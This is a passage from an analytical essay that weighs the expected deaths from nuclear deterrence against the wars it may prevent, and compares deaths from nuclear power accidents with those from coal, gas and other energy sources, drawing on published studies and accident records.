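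He also calls it inappropriate to multiply likelihood by consequences for nuclear war, because the product hides the difference between a remote chance of a huge war and a good chance of a small attack. Governments would prepare for those two differently. That is a reason to calculate each kind of war separately before adding the results, but not a reason to avoid multiplying. Anyone who supports or opposes deterrence because of its risks is weighing likelihood and consequences somehow, and it is better to make the method explicit.

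Multiplying the yearly risk of nuclear war by its possible death toll gives a very wide range of expected deaths. Hellman's yearly risk of full-scale war, for the one kind of crisis he studied, runs from 0.02% to 0.5%. The death toll might be 360 million if the smoke did little harm, or about 5.7 billion if everyone without food in the worst famine estimate died. Expected deaths then range from 72,000 to 28 million a year. The tournament forecasts give a narrower range, with a yearly risk of 0.05% to 0.11% of losing at least a tenth of humanity, or at least 400,000 to 900,000 expected deaths a year. That narrower range is not evidence of precision, because individual forecasters' estimates differ widely.

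Nuclear weapons are also harder to assess because, unlike with the invented technology, the probability of a catastrophe depends partly on its size. The prospect of a terrible war helps deter countries from starting one. Scouras therefore warns that cutting arsenals might make war more likely, even though it would presumably reduce the number of deaths if one occurred, and he doesn't think anyone knows which effect would be larger.

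## Whether deterrence is worth its risk

The argument for accepting a yearly risk of nuclear war is that nuclear weapons prevent other wars, especially wars between great powers. Two such wars killed tens of millions of people in the first half of the twentieth century, and no war on that scale has occurred since 1945. If nuclear weapons are the reason, they have saved a great many lives. But nobody can count the wars that would have happened without them, so even the everyday benefit of deterrence is an estimate.

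### The wars that didn't happen

In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, Rendall (2007) sets out the optimists' case for nuclear deterrence before attacking it. A government may start a conventional war without being sure of winning, because it can hope for a quick victory or a defeat with limited losses. But a government that provokes nuclear retaliation against its cities can be certain of losing, and fear of retaliation may be enough to stop it. Kenneth Waltz, the best known of the optimists, thought leaders would stop taking such risks once they had to ask whether they would lose two cities or ten. The optimists also expect fewer arms races and conquests, because a country that can already destroy its rival gains little from more weapons or more land.

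The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argues that the peace would have held without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The First World War had been about as destructive for many of the countries involved, and its memory didn't prevent the second. Mueller thinks that was because Germany and others still wanted territory. After 1945, the only two powers able to start a world war had both just won one, and each dominated its own sphere. Soviet ideology also favoured revolution and subversion over invasion.

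The last restraint Mueller lists is fear of escalation, which he thinks would have existed without nuclear weapons. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it couldn't have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing it down, as the Americans had done to Japan after Pearl Harbor. Stalin knew how much American factories could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and more combat vehicles than Germany had owned in 1939.

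A later restatement of this case from the Cato Institute adds evidence from the Soviet side. The historian Vojtech Mastny found in the Warsaw Pact's documents that all its war scenarios assumed NATO would attack first. This is good evidence that the Soviets had no planned invasion for nuclear weapons to deter, but weaker evidence about unplanned wars, such as one that grows out of a crisis over Berlin. The officers who wrote the scenarios also already knew that NATO had the bomb. Mueller's argument works best for two satisfied great powers. The restatement grants that nuclear weapons might help against a reckless fanatic in charge of a major country, and calls their contribution "extra insurance against an unlikely calamity". People buy fire extinguishers for the same reason, so this insurance could still be worth having if its downsides were small enough.

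The length of the peace doesn't settle the matter either. Rendall (2022) writes in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that great-power wars have come about twice a century in the modern era, and that their absence since 1945 might be chance. At a constant rate of 2% a year, the probability of 81 years without one is about 20%. If nuclear weapons had made such wars impossible, it would be 100%, so the peace is five times as likely under that hypothesis as under a constant 2% rate. If they had only halved the risk, the peace would be a little over twice as likely. By the rule of three, it would have to last until 2095 to exclude a 2% rate at 95% confidence.

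In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He modelled 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as random events whose rate and typical size never change. Large wars came about half as often after the Second World War as before it, but the model could produce a lull like that by chance. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Large wars are so infrequent that a real fall in the risk would take a century or two to show up in a count of them, so his result doesn't show that the peace was luck.

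Even a proven decline in war wouldn't show that nuclear weapons caused it, so some researchers compare pairs of states instead. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs, though they took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one of the two had nuclear weapons, war was more likely. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed these findings in 2015. They pointed out that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which is hard to believe. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference in the risk of war between nuclear pairs and others.

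The data can't support a confident answer. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the years for which each pair of them has been armed add up to about 1,500. If no pair had ever fought, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their rate of war at 0.2% a year per pair. If every pair among the world's 195 or so countries went to war at that rate, about 38 wars would start each year, so even a perfect record wouldn't rule out nuclear pairs being far more warlike than average. In fact, India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. And some pairs, such as Britain and France, would almost certainly have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons.

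### Calculating a break-even risk

Suppose, though, that deterrence works as well as its defenders hope. It removes a 2% yearly chance of a great-power war that would kill 50 million people, which saves 1 million expected lives a year. If a failure of deterrence would kill 1 billion, the break-even probability for the nuclear risk that deterrence adds is

p\* = 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.1% a year

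The inputs are only illustrative. Most great-power wars have killed far fewer than 50 million people, so combining that toll with a 2% rate favors deterrence. But Mueller expects a third world war fought without nuclear weapons to be even more destructive than the second. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved per year | Deaths if deterrence fails | Break-even risk per year |
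|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| A conventional world war would kill 100 million | 2 million | 1 billion | 0.2% |
| Without nuclear weapons, the yearly chance of such a war would be only 0.5% | 250,000 | 1 billion | 0.025% |
| Smoke from a nuclear war does little harm | 1 million | 360 million | 0.28% |
| The worst famine estimate is right | 1 million | 5.7 billion | 0.018% |

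Forecasts of nuclear war fall on both sides of these limits. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey put the chance at about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.05%. If the kind of war they were forecasting would kill 400 million people on average, the experts' figure implies 1 million expected deaths a year, which cancels the benefit in the starting case. At that probability, deterrence would save lives on balance only if the average death toll were lower.

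Deterrence also costs money. The Cato Institute's article puts American spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War at $5 trillion to $10 trillion. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that is equivalent to 350,000 to 700,000 lives, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 a year. Optimists reply that nuclear weapons are cheaper than the soldiers a country would otherwise need. Either way, the sum is tiny next to a million expected lives a year, so it hardly affects the comparison.

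Disarmament matters much more, because it wouldn't reduce the risk of nuclear war to zero. People would still know how to build the weapons, and Rendall concedes that states can't reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict. According to *Moral and Political Necessities*, the nuclear states resist abolition partly because they fear the instability it might bring. If r is the yearly risk of nuclear war after disarmament and M is the number of extra people it would kill, the limit on the risk under deterrence rises to

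p\* = (b + rM) / L

Suppose one in ten of the great-power wars in the starting case led to a rush to rearm and then to a small nuclear war that killed another 200 million people. This would have a 0.2% chance of happening each year, adding 400,000 expected deaths a year. Deterrence would then be worth keeping if its own risk of nuclear war were no more than 0.14% a year. If the war after rearmament killed an extra billion people instead, the limit would be 0.3%, which is above the experts' estimate. The case for abolition therefore depends heavily on whether the disarmed countries could be stopped from cheating or rearming.

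### Crises that look free

A government that threatens nuclear war and gets its way without fighting has still risked a war. An assessment of the threat should include the expected harm from that risk, whether or not war followed. The defence analyst Ivan Oelrich calls leaving it out the insurer's fallacy. An insurer who sells hurricane cover and books every premium as profit makes the same mistake, and may look very successful for years before a hurricane ruins the company.

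The Cuban missile crisis ended with the Soviet missiles withdrawn and no nuclear war. Suppose a war in 1962 would have killed 100 million people. Even on Bundy's figure of up to 1 in 100, expected deaths would be as many as 1 million, which equals a year of the benefit claimed for deterrence in the starting case. Kennedy's lower figure of one in three gives about 33 million expected deaths, or about 33 years of that benefit. Removing the missiles might have justified such a risk if leaving them there would have made a later war likely enough, but one has to make that argument rather than just point to the good outcome.

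Rendall finds the same error in a US Defense Department document that treated an apparent fall in wartime deaths since 1945 as evidence that American nuclear weapons are desirable. He points out that over a few decades, the most likely number of deaths from nuclear war may be zero even though the expected number is large.

Correcting the fallacy can lead to counting some of the risk twice. If the break-even calculation already includes a yearly risk of nuclear war, it shouldn't also include a separate risk for each crisis, because much of the yearly risk comes from crises. Backing down also has an expected harm if it encourages the other side to demand more.

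### Lackey's case for disarming alone

In the early 1980s, as Cold War tensions rose, philosophers and political scientists argued about whether deterrence was morally acceptable. Sagan recalls in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that the American Catholic bishops gave it a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a stage on the way to disarmament. In 1982 the philosopher Douglas Lackey went further, arguing that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. His *Immoral Risks* (1985) summarises the argument in four steps.

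1. Under deterrence, the most likely kind of nuclear war is one in which both sides fire. After American disarmament, it is a one-sided attack on the United States.
2. The two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as the one-sided attack.
3. If lives are what matters, deterrence is therefore better only if it makes the two-sided war more than fifteen times less likely than the one-sided attack would be.
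4. Deterrence doesn't reduce the risk by that much, so disarming is better.

The third step is multiplication, and the second is plausible only if the one-sided attack is small. If a two-sided war would kill 300 million people, a ratio of at least fifteen requires the one-sided attack to kill no more than 20 million. That may be reasonable, since an attacker who doesn't fear retaliation could stop after a city or two. But a massive attack on American cities might cause a famine even without retaliation, and the ratio would then be much lower.

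Nobody has data for the fourth step. The nearest real case may be Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. Russia later invaded it with conventional forces. One country's experience proves little, especially as Ukraine never had full control of those weapons. But it does point to a risk the comparison leaves out, that a disarmed country can be conquered or blackmailed without a nuclear attack. Lackey considered blackmail in his longer works, but the fifteen-to-one sum includes only deaths from nuclear weapons.

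Lackey also compared deterrence with driving. Suppose a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. It would take 10,000 years of driving to kill as many people as the war. Lackey doubted that anyone could honestly expect deterrence between superpowers to last that long without a catastrophe. The comparison usefully puts an everyday harm and a rare one on the same scale, but it leaves out what people get in return for each risk. Most of the people at risk from deterrence get very little. By Lackey's count, the five countries that practised it in 1985 held 33% of the world's population, and everyone else risked fallout and famine without having agreed to it.

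### Kavka's principle

Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, had defended deterrence in 1980. He thought a superpower had to choose between keeping its weapons, with a smaller risk of nuclear war, and giving them up, with a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. He argued that neither of the usual rules for decisions under uncertainty fits this choice very well.

Nobody had reliable probabilities or utilities to put into an expected-utility sum. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, doesn't need probabilities. It favours disarmament because two-sided nuclear war is the worst outcome on the list. But it would do so even if the chance of war were one in a trillion and domination were certain, which makes the rule hard to accept.

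Kavka proposed choosing the option least likely to lead to disaster. He meant this for cases where people can rank the risks but can't measure them, and where the possible disasters are roughly the same in scale. If nuclear war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, the principle permits deterrence.

Whether it makes sense to minimise the chance of disaster depends on how much worse one disaster is than the other. Suppose one treatment has a 3% chance of killing the patient and another has a 15% chance of costing them a leg. The choice is difficult, and some people would take the first treatment because it makes a disaster less likely. If the second treatment threatened only a toe, almost everyone would choose it. With those probabilities, minimising the chance of disaster agrees with expected value only if the graver disaster is less than five times as bad as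 the lesser one. If nuclear war is fifty times as bad as domination, a 3% chance of war is ten times as bad as a 15% chance of domination, yet Kavka's principle of minimising the chance of disaster still favours deterrence. Kavka wanted to do without numbers, but one needs rough estimates to know whether his principle applies.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), Jeff McMahan argues that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination. He argues that most people in the West would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already under it did. Those who disagreed could still choose death, whereas a nuclear war would kill people regardless of their wishes. Its survivors would probably live under an authoritarian government anyway. McMahan puts most weight on future generations, because he thinks it matters far more that they exist than that they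 live free of Soviet rule.

McMahan's alternative to Kavka's principle is to accept a higher chance of the lesser disaster in return for a lower chance of the graver one, as long as the increase isn't significantly larger than the decrease and nothing else outweighs the gain. If we use the figures from the medical example and assume that disarmament leaves no nuclear risk, disarming lowers the chance of war by 3 percentage points but raises the chance of domination by 15, so his rule doesn't support it. He favours disarmament because he believes that non-nuclear defence would raise the chance of domination by not much more than it lowered the chance of war, and perhaps by less.

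So the disagreement is partly factual. McMahan admits that if the risk of nuclear war under deterrence is very low, disarmament can't reduce that risk by much but could raise the risk of domination a good deal. He thought the probability of war within 30 years was significant. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a probability of about 1.5% over 30 years, and the experts' imply about 7%, so someone who trusts the lower figure has a reason to doubt his argument even if they agree with him about which disaster is worse. But those forecasts cover a different period, and the 1980s may well have been more dangerous.

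Kavka's claim that the disasters are comparable looks weaker in hindsight. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Rendall suggests that Soviet rule over a conquered United States might have lasted a few decades, while the effects of a large nuclear war could be permanent. But neither the superpowers nor the philosophers could have known in 1980 that the Soviet Union would collapse so soon, and a regime with all the nuclear weapons might have lasted longer.

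Some critics reject all these comparisons because deterrence involves an intention to kill millions of civilians in retaliation. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, answers that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, if the purpose of forming it is to prevent the attack that would trigger it. He restricts the argument to cases in which having the intention does much more good than harm. Whether deterrence is such a case depends on how likely it is to work and what happens if it fails.

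Kavka also considers less brutal threats, such as retaliating only against military targets far from cities. These might reduce the death toll of a war, but he worries that they would also make war more likely. Deterrence has to work against reckless leaders as well as cautious ones, and the democracies took a long time to recognise what kind of leader Hitler was. He grants that nobody really knows whether a milder threat deters less. If it does, it could leave even the enemy's civilians in more danger.

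### Who pays when deterrence fails

An expected-value sum adds up lives regardless of when people live, and Rendall thinks this leaves out an unfairness between generations. Deterrence protects people alive today, but if it makes nuclear war unlikely in any given year, the war will probably come after they are dead and harm everyone who lives afterwards. In his 2022 article, Rendall calls deterrence a front-loaded good, an idea he takes from Stephen Gardiner's work on fossil fuels. Until the war comes, each generation in the nuclear states might reasonably judge that the weapons are good for it.

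At the starting case's break-even risk of 0.1% a year, someone with 30 years left to live has a 3% chance of seeing a nuclear war, and someone born 300 years from now has a 26% chance of being born after one. At 1% a year, those chances rise to 26% and 95%. Rendall argues that people who didn't know which century they would be born in would never agree to this. He also objects on grounds of fairness, because later generations deserve opportunities as good as ours, and on utilitarian grounds, because the suffering after a war could last for centuries or millennia.

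Nye replies that the yearly risk can keep falling, as in Garwin's example, and later generations would then inherit much less of it. Rendall thinks a steady 20% annual reduction is optimistic even for a liberal, and he sees no reason for people who see conflict as a permanent part of international politics to expect any decline. Nye also asks why we should assume that the next generation would want only life, without liberty. Rendall answers by imagining that the Crusaders had discovered nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone now would think they had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian, and our own political ideals may seem just as temporary in a thousand years.

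Another objection comes from the non-identity problem. A policy as large as deterrence changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a war comes in 2300, the people living in its ruins would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the policy harmed them. Rendall thinks this argument proves too much, because it would also mean that squandering the world's resources harms nobody in the far future. His reply is persuasive, but it matters less for a simple count of lives lost and saved, because that count doesn't depend on who the victims are.

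A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes the damage lasts. Rendall says that if only one generation stood to suffer, deterrence might be defensible on contractual or utilitarian grounds, since earlier generations would have had the benefit. If the world recovers from a nuclear war within a century, and the risk of war is 0.1% a year, a person born 300 or 3,000 years from now has about a 10% chance of being born within a hundred years after a war. That is still worse than our 3%, but it no longer grows with time. If the war permanently ruined the climate or ended civilisation, the imbalance would be as bad as Rendall says. The famine studies cover the first years after a war, so they don't show which of these outcomes is more likely.

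It is also unclear whether people keep the weapons because they expect the harm to fall on others. In two surveys from 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Rendall suggests that they still don't expect an attack soon. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why nuclear war wasn't their greatest worry, the most common answer was that it was a problem for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. That looks more like procrastination than selfishness, although it would leave later generations no better off.

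### Fewer weapons instead of none

Rendall still doesn't recommend that Russia and the United States disarm completely under present conditions, because a failed attempt could make catastrophic war more likely. He wants each to cut its arsenal to around 200 warheads. If the optimists are right that a country needs only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage, such an arsenal should deter as well as a large one. He would accept a somewhat higher chance of war to make any war smaller, partly because more of the harm would then fall on the people who chose the policy.

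The break-even method also applies to cutting nuclear arsenals. If small arsenals prevent as many conventional wars as large ones, that benefit is the same either way, and only the nuclear risk matters to the choice. Suppose cuts would reduce the toll of a nuclear war from 1 billion to 400 million. They would save lives unless they made such a war more than two and a half times as likely. Scouras is right that nobody knows how cuts would affect that probability, but we can at least calculate how large an increase would outweigh the lower toll.

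The toll might not fall that far. In the famine study by Xia, Robock and colleagues, a war with only 100 small weapons left 255 million people without food, and Russian and American warheads are much more powerful. Rendall mentions proposals for deterrents that would avoid nuclear winter, for example by threatening to disable an enemy's electrical systems instead of burning its cities. Nobody has tested whether these would deter an enemy, and Kavka's worry about milder threats also applies to them.

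These estimates are too close to show whether nuclear deterrence leads to fewer deaths than a world without nuclear weapons would. The case for deterrence would be weaker if there were good evidence that great-power war would have been rare anyway, or a reliable way to stop disarmed states from rearming. The case for very large arsenals is weaker than the case for deterrence itself, because it depends on the extra warheads preventing wars that a few hundred wouldn't. Larger arsenals could still be the better choice if cutting them multiplied the risk of war several times over, or if most of the deaths in a nuclear war would occur even with small arsenals.

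## Nuclear power and the deaths from its alternatives

The feared accident at a nuclear power station is a meltdown, in which the reactor's fuel overheats, melts and may release radioactive material over a wide area. Major meltdowns have happened at three commercial stations: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. We can therefore check engineers' forecasts against the record, whereas estimates of the harm from a failure of nuclear deterrence come from models because nobody has seen one. We can also compare the deaths from these accidents with those from the coal and gas that people would otherwise burn.

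### Multiplying the chances of a meltdown

The first official estimates of reactor risk were little more than opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

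In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) used a calculation instead of the poll. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the work, which took three years and cost $3 million. Their main tool was the event tree, which starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The analyst estimates the chance that each system fails using fault trees, the diagrams that Barrett and colleagues later used for false alarms. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for all the paths that end in a damaged core.

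If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency pumps fail once in every 100 times they are needed, and the backup pumps fail once in every 50, the probability of all three happening is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5 million per reactor-year. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the probabilities of the different paths to core damage add up to 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one damaged core every 26,316 reactor-years.

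This only works if the analyst knows how the failures are related. If half the events that disable the emergency pumps also disable the backups, the last factor is 1/2 instead of 1/50, and the path becomes 25 times as likely. An event tree can include such links only if someone thinks of them.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people, if any. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. An NRC history says the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" hid the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that if the numbers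 were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4, and that they were more likely too pessimistic.

By 2021 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 18,000 reactor-years. The forecast rate of 1 meltdown accident per 20,000 reactor-years implies 0.9 accidents in that time. There were three major ones, and if the forecast were right, the chance of at least three would have been about 6%. The observed rate is about 1 in 6,000 reactor-years, a little over three times the forecast, so the industry's limit of 4 has just about held.

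The comparison is rough because the study examined two American designs and not the Soviet type that exploded at Chernobyl. American reactors alone have had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in about 4,500 reactor-years, while the forecast implied about 0.2. A valve there stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as a large part of the risk. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors at once, and three of them melted. Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures is misleading when one event can cause several of them.

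### How many people each fuel kills

An accident rate is little help in judging whether nuclear power is worth having, because the alternatives also kill people. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, oil 18, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03.

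The nuclear figure comes from dividing 2,747 deaths by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. Chernobyl accounts for 433 of the deaths and Fukushima for 2,314, mostly from the evacuation. The Chernobyl figure includes 30 people who died from the blast or acute radiation sickness, 19 who survived the sickness but died later, and 369 in the general population.

Other counts of Chernobyl's victims are much higher because they include cancers that nobody can trace to the accident. Researchers usually estimate these by assuming that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small. If 500 million people each faced an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, about 5,000 would die, far too few to detect among the population's other cancers. If very small doses do less harm than this assumption implies, the estimate is too high.

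An older version of the comparison used 4,000 deaths for Chernobyl, based on World Health Organization estimates. Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* (2017) quotes an even earlier version, which put the toll in the tens of thousands. The table shows how these counts affect the ranking if Fukushima's toll stays at 2,314. The last row gives the toll that would make nuclear power as deadly as gas.

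| Deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Gas compared with nuclear | Coal compared with nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | 106 times as deadly | 880 times |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 46 times | 380 times |
| 40,000 | 0.44 | 7 times | 57 times |
| 288,000 | 3 | Equal | 8 times |

The higher counts should be taken seriously because deaths from air pollution are also statistical estimates, and it would be inconsistent to count people whom pollution probably killed but leave out people whom radiation probably killed. Even on those counts, nuclear power is much safer than coal and gas. Compared with wind (0.04) and solar (0.02), it is about as deadly on the lowest count and at least ten times as deadly if Chernobyl killed 40,000.

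The coal and gas figures are probably too low. They come from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have fairly good pollution controls, and the Our World in Data chart still used them in May 2026. More recent research on air pollution suggests that electricity from fossil fuels kills 1.1 to 2.55 million people a year, four to nine times as many as these figures imply.

### Closing reactors in Germany and Japan

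The effect of closing a reactor depends on which power stations replace its output, so a comparison of averages doesn't show it. Germany shut about half its nuclear capacity in 2011, after Fukushima. *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, using hourly data and a machine-learning model of each power station. The model predicted output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and the limits of the transmission lines.

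Coal and imported electricity filled most of the gap left by Germany's nuclear phase-out, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution killed more people. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that the effects lasted through 2019, the last year of the data, yet 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but struggle to link a death from air pollution to a particular chimney.

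The policy did remove some accident risk. At the observed rate of one major accident per 6,000 reactor-years, the eight reactors Germany closed in 2011 would have had one every 750 years on average. That accident would have to do €2.25 trillion to €6 trillion of damage to offset the cost of closing them. The low end is well over half of Germany's annual economic output. Counting the nuclear waste avoided would lower the threshold somewhat, but the researchers conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

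*The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 19,200 premature deaths to the extra coal. This estimate is harder to rely on than the one by Jarvis and his colleagues because it applies general health factors to the fuel burned, whereas they modelled individual power stations.

After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors stopped, and the imported fossil fuels that replaced them made electricity more expensive, especially in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Using these regional differences, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that the higher prices led households to use less electricity and increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population.

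If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600 deaths. Neidell and colleagues put the toll of the accident itself at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The extrapolation is uncertain, and subsidised heating might have prevented many of the deaths without restarting a reactor. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra pollution, so the shutdown's full death toll was probably higher.

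### Reactors that were never built

Fear of accidents may have done more harm by stopping new reactors than by closing old ones. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, compares reactor numbers in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year. Democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer.

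They argue that the fossil-fuel industry exploited the public's fear. Members of the US Congress who received more of the industry's money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often, but showed no greater interest in other safety issues. Old reactors ran past their planned retirement dates because there were few new ones to replace them. Older reactors have more reported accidents, so the reaction to one accident may have made another more likely.

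The timing weakens the case that Chernobyl caused the slowdown in nuclear power after 1986. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, and a reactor takes years to build, so some of the slowdown reflects decisions made before the accident. Oil prices also collapsed early in 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as only one of several causes, and GZERO Media (2026) points out that worldwide capacity kept rising, but more slowly.

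Makarin and colleagues estimate that people lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because of the missing reactors, but they warn against taking the number literally. It looks high. If each person who died lost ten years, it would mean about 32 million deaths since 1986, or over 800,000 a year, which is a third to three-quarters of recent estimates of deaths from all fossil-fuel electricity. Yet even 1% of their figure would be about 3 million life-years, compared with 800,000 from the accident itself if Chernobyl killed 40,000 people who each lost 20 years.

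It isn't obvious whether the harm caused by public fear of nuclear power should count against the technology. A minister deciding whether to build a reactor should count it, because an accident there could lead voters to demand coal instead. After an accident, though, a minister can still prevent much of this harm, so it shouldn't be used as a reason to close reactors.

### Accidents worse than Fukushima

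The calculations so far assume that future accidents will resemble past ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) gives good reasons to doubt this. It estimates the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, including evacuation, clean-up and $6 million per death. Fukushima alone made up nearly 60% of the total, so the same calculation in 2010, a year before that accident, would have missed more than half the cost.

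They found that accidents costing over $20 million became rarer, falling to 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, and that their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents came to account for much more of the damage. Costs after 1980 fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a cost above x is proportional to x^(−α), with α about 0.55. Accidents ten times as costly are then only about 3.5 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the expected cost than the one before.

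For any α of 1 or less, the expected cost is mathematically infinite. Real accidents can do only finite damage, so in practice the expected cost depends on how large the worst one could be. The table gives the expected accident cost per terawatt-hour for different maximum costs, assuming 0.0025 accidents per reactor-year and about 6 terawatt-hours per reactor-year. The last column uses an even heavier tail, with an α of 0.4, which *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) derives from Fukushima's share of the damage.

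| Cost of the worst possible accident | Expected cost if α = 0.55 | Expected cost if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1.3 million | $3.6 million |
| $10 trillion | $3.6 million | $14 million |
| $100 trillion | $10 million | $57 million |

At the same $6 million per death, deaths from gas cost $18 million per terawatt-hour and deaths from coal $150 million. With an α of 0.55, nuclear power would match gas only if the worst accident could cost about $350 trillion, some three times the world's annual output. With an α of 0.4, about $15 trillion would be enough. So the heavy tail could reverse nuclear power's ranking against gas on pessimistic assumptions, but hardly against coal. Gas also emits roughly 450,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terawatt-hour, which would add about €35 million to its cost at the European carbon price of €78 a tonne that WePlanet cites.

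Wheatley and colleagues found signs that the very largest accidents are worse than even a Pareto distribution predicts, because a release of radiation beyond a certain size can run out of control. They estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the same chance of one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years. They also report that statistical studies almost always find more accidents than event trees predict. Specialists in event trees reply that many of their studies cover only failures that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify quoting the results of those studies as the total risk.

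Deaths need to be checked separately from financial costs, because Fukushima was enormously expensive but killed far fewer people than its cost might suggest. The world's reactors produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year. At that output, nuclear power would have to cause about 8,000 deaths a year to be as deadly as gas, and about 67,500 to be as deadly as coal. If Chernobyl killed 4,000 people, nuclear power would match gas with two such accidents a year and coal with 17. If Chernobyl killed 40,000, nuclear power would match gas with one such accident every five years and coal with nearly two a year.

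Hydropower shows why a few decades of data can't rule out a single much larger disaster. Dams caused about 176,000 deaths from 1965 to 2021, roughly 171,000 of them from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao Dam in China. Without that failure, Our World in Data would put hydropower at 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour instead of 1.3. Radiation usually kills more slowly than a flood and gives people more time to leave, so a reactor accident that deadly seems much less likely, but the accident record alone can't prove it.

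### Lost land and nuclear weapons

Counting deaths leaves out people who survive but lose their homes. Chernobyl contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation, according to Scientific American, an area somewhat larger than Luxembourg. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the emergency response and later decontamination cost $68 billion and involved more than 500,000 workers. Belarus, where most of the fallout landed, spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991. Wheatley and colleagues include evacuation and clean-up in their cost estimates, but a monetary figure probably understates the harm to people who permanently lose their town.

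Evacuation can also be the deadliest part of an accident. At Fukushima, it caused 1,232 deaths, compared with 130 projected from radiation. A more selective evacuation would have exposed more people to radiation but might well have saved lives overall. Officials had to decide before they knew how large the release would be.

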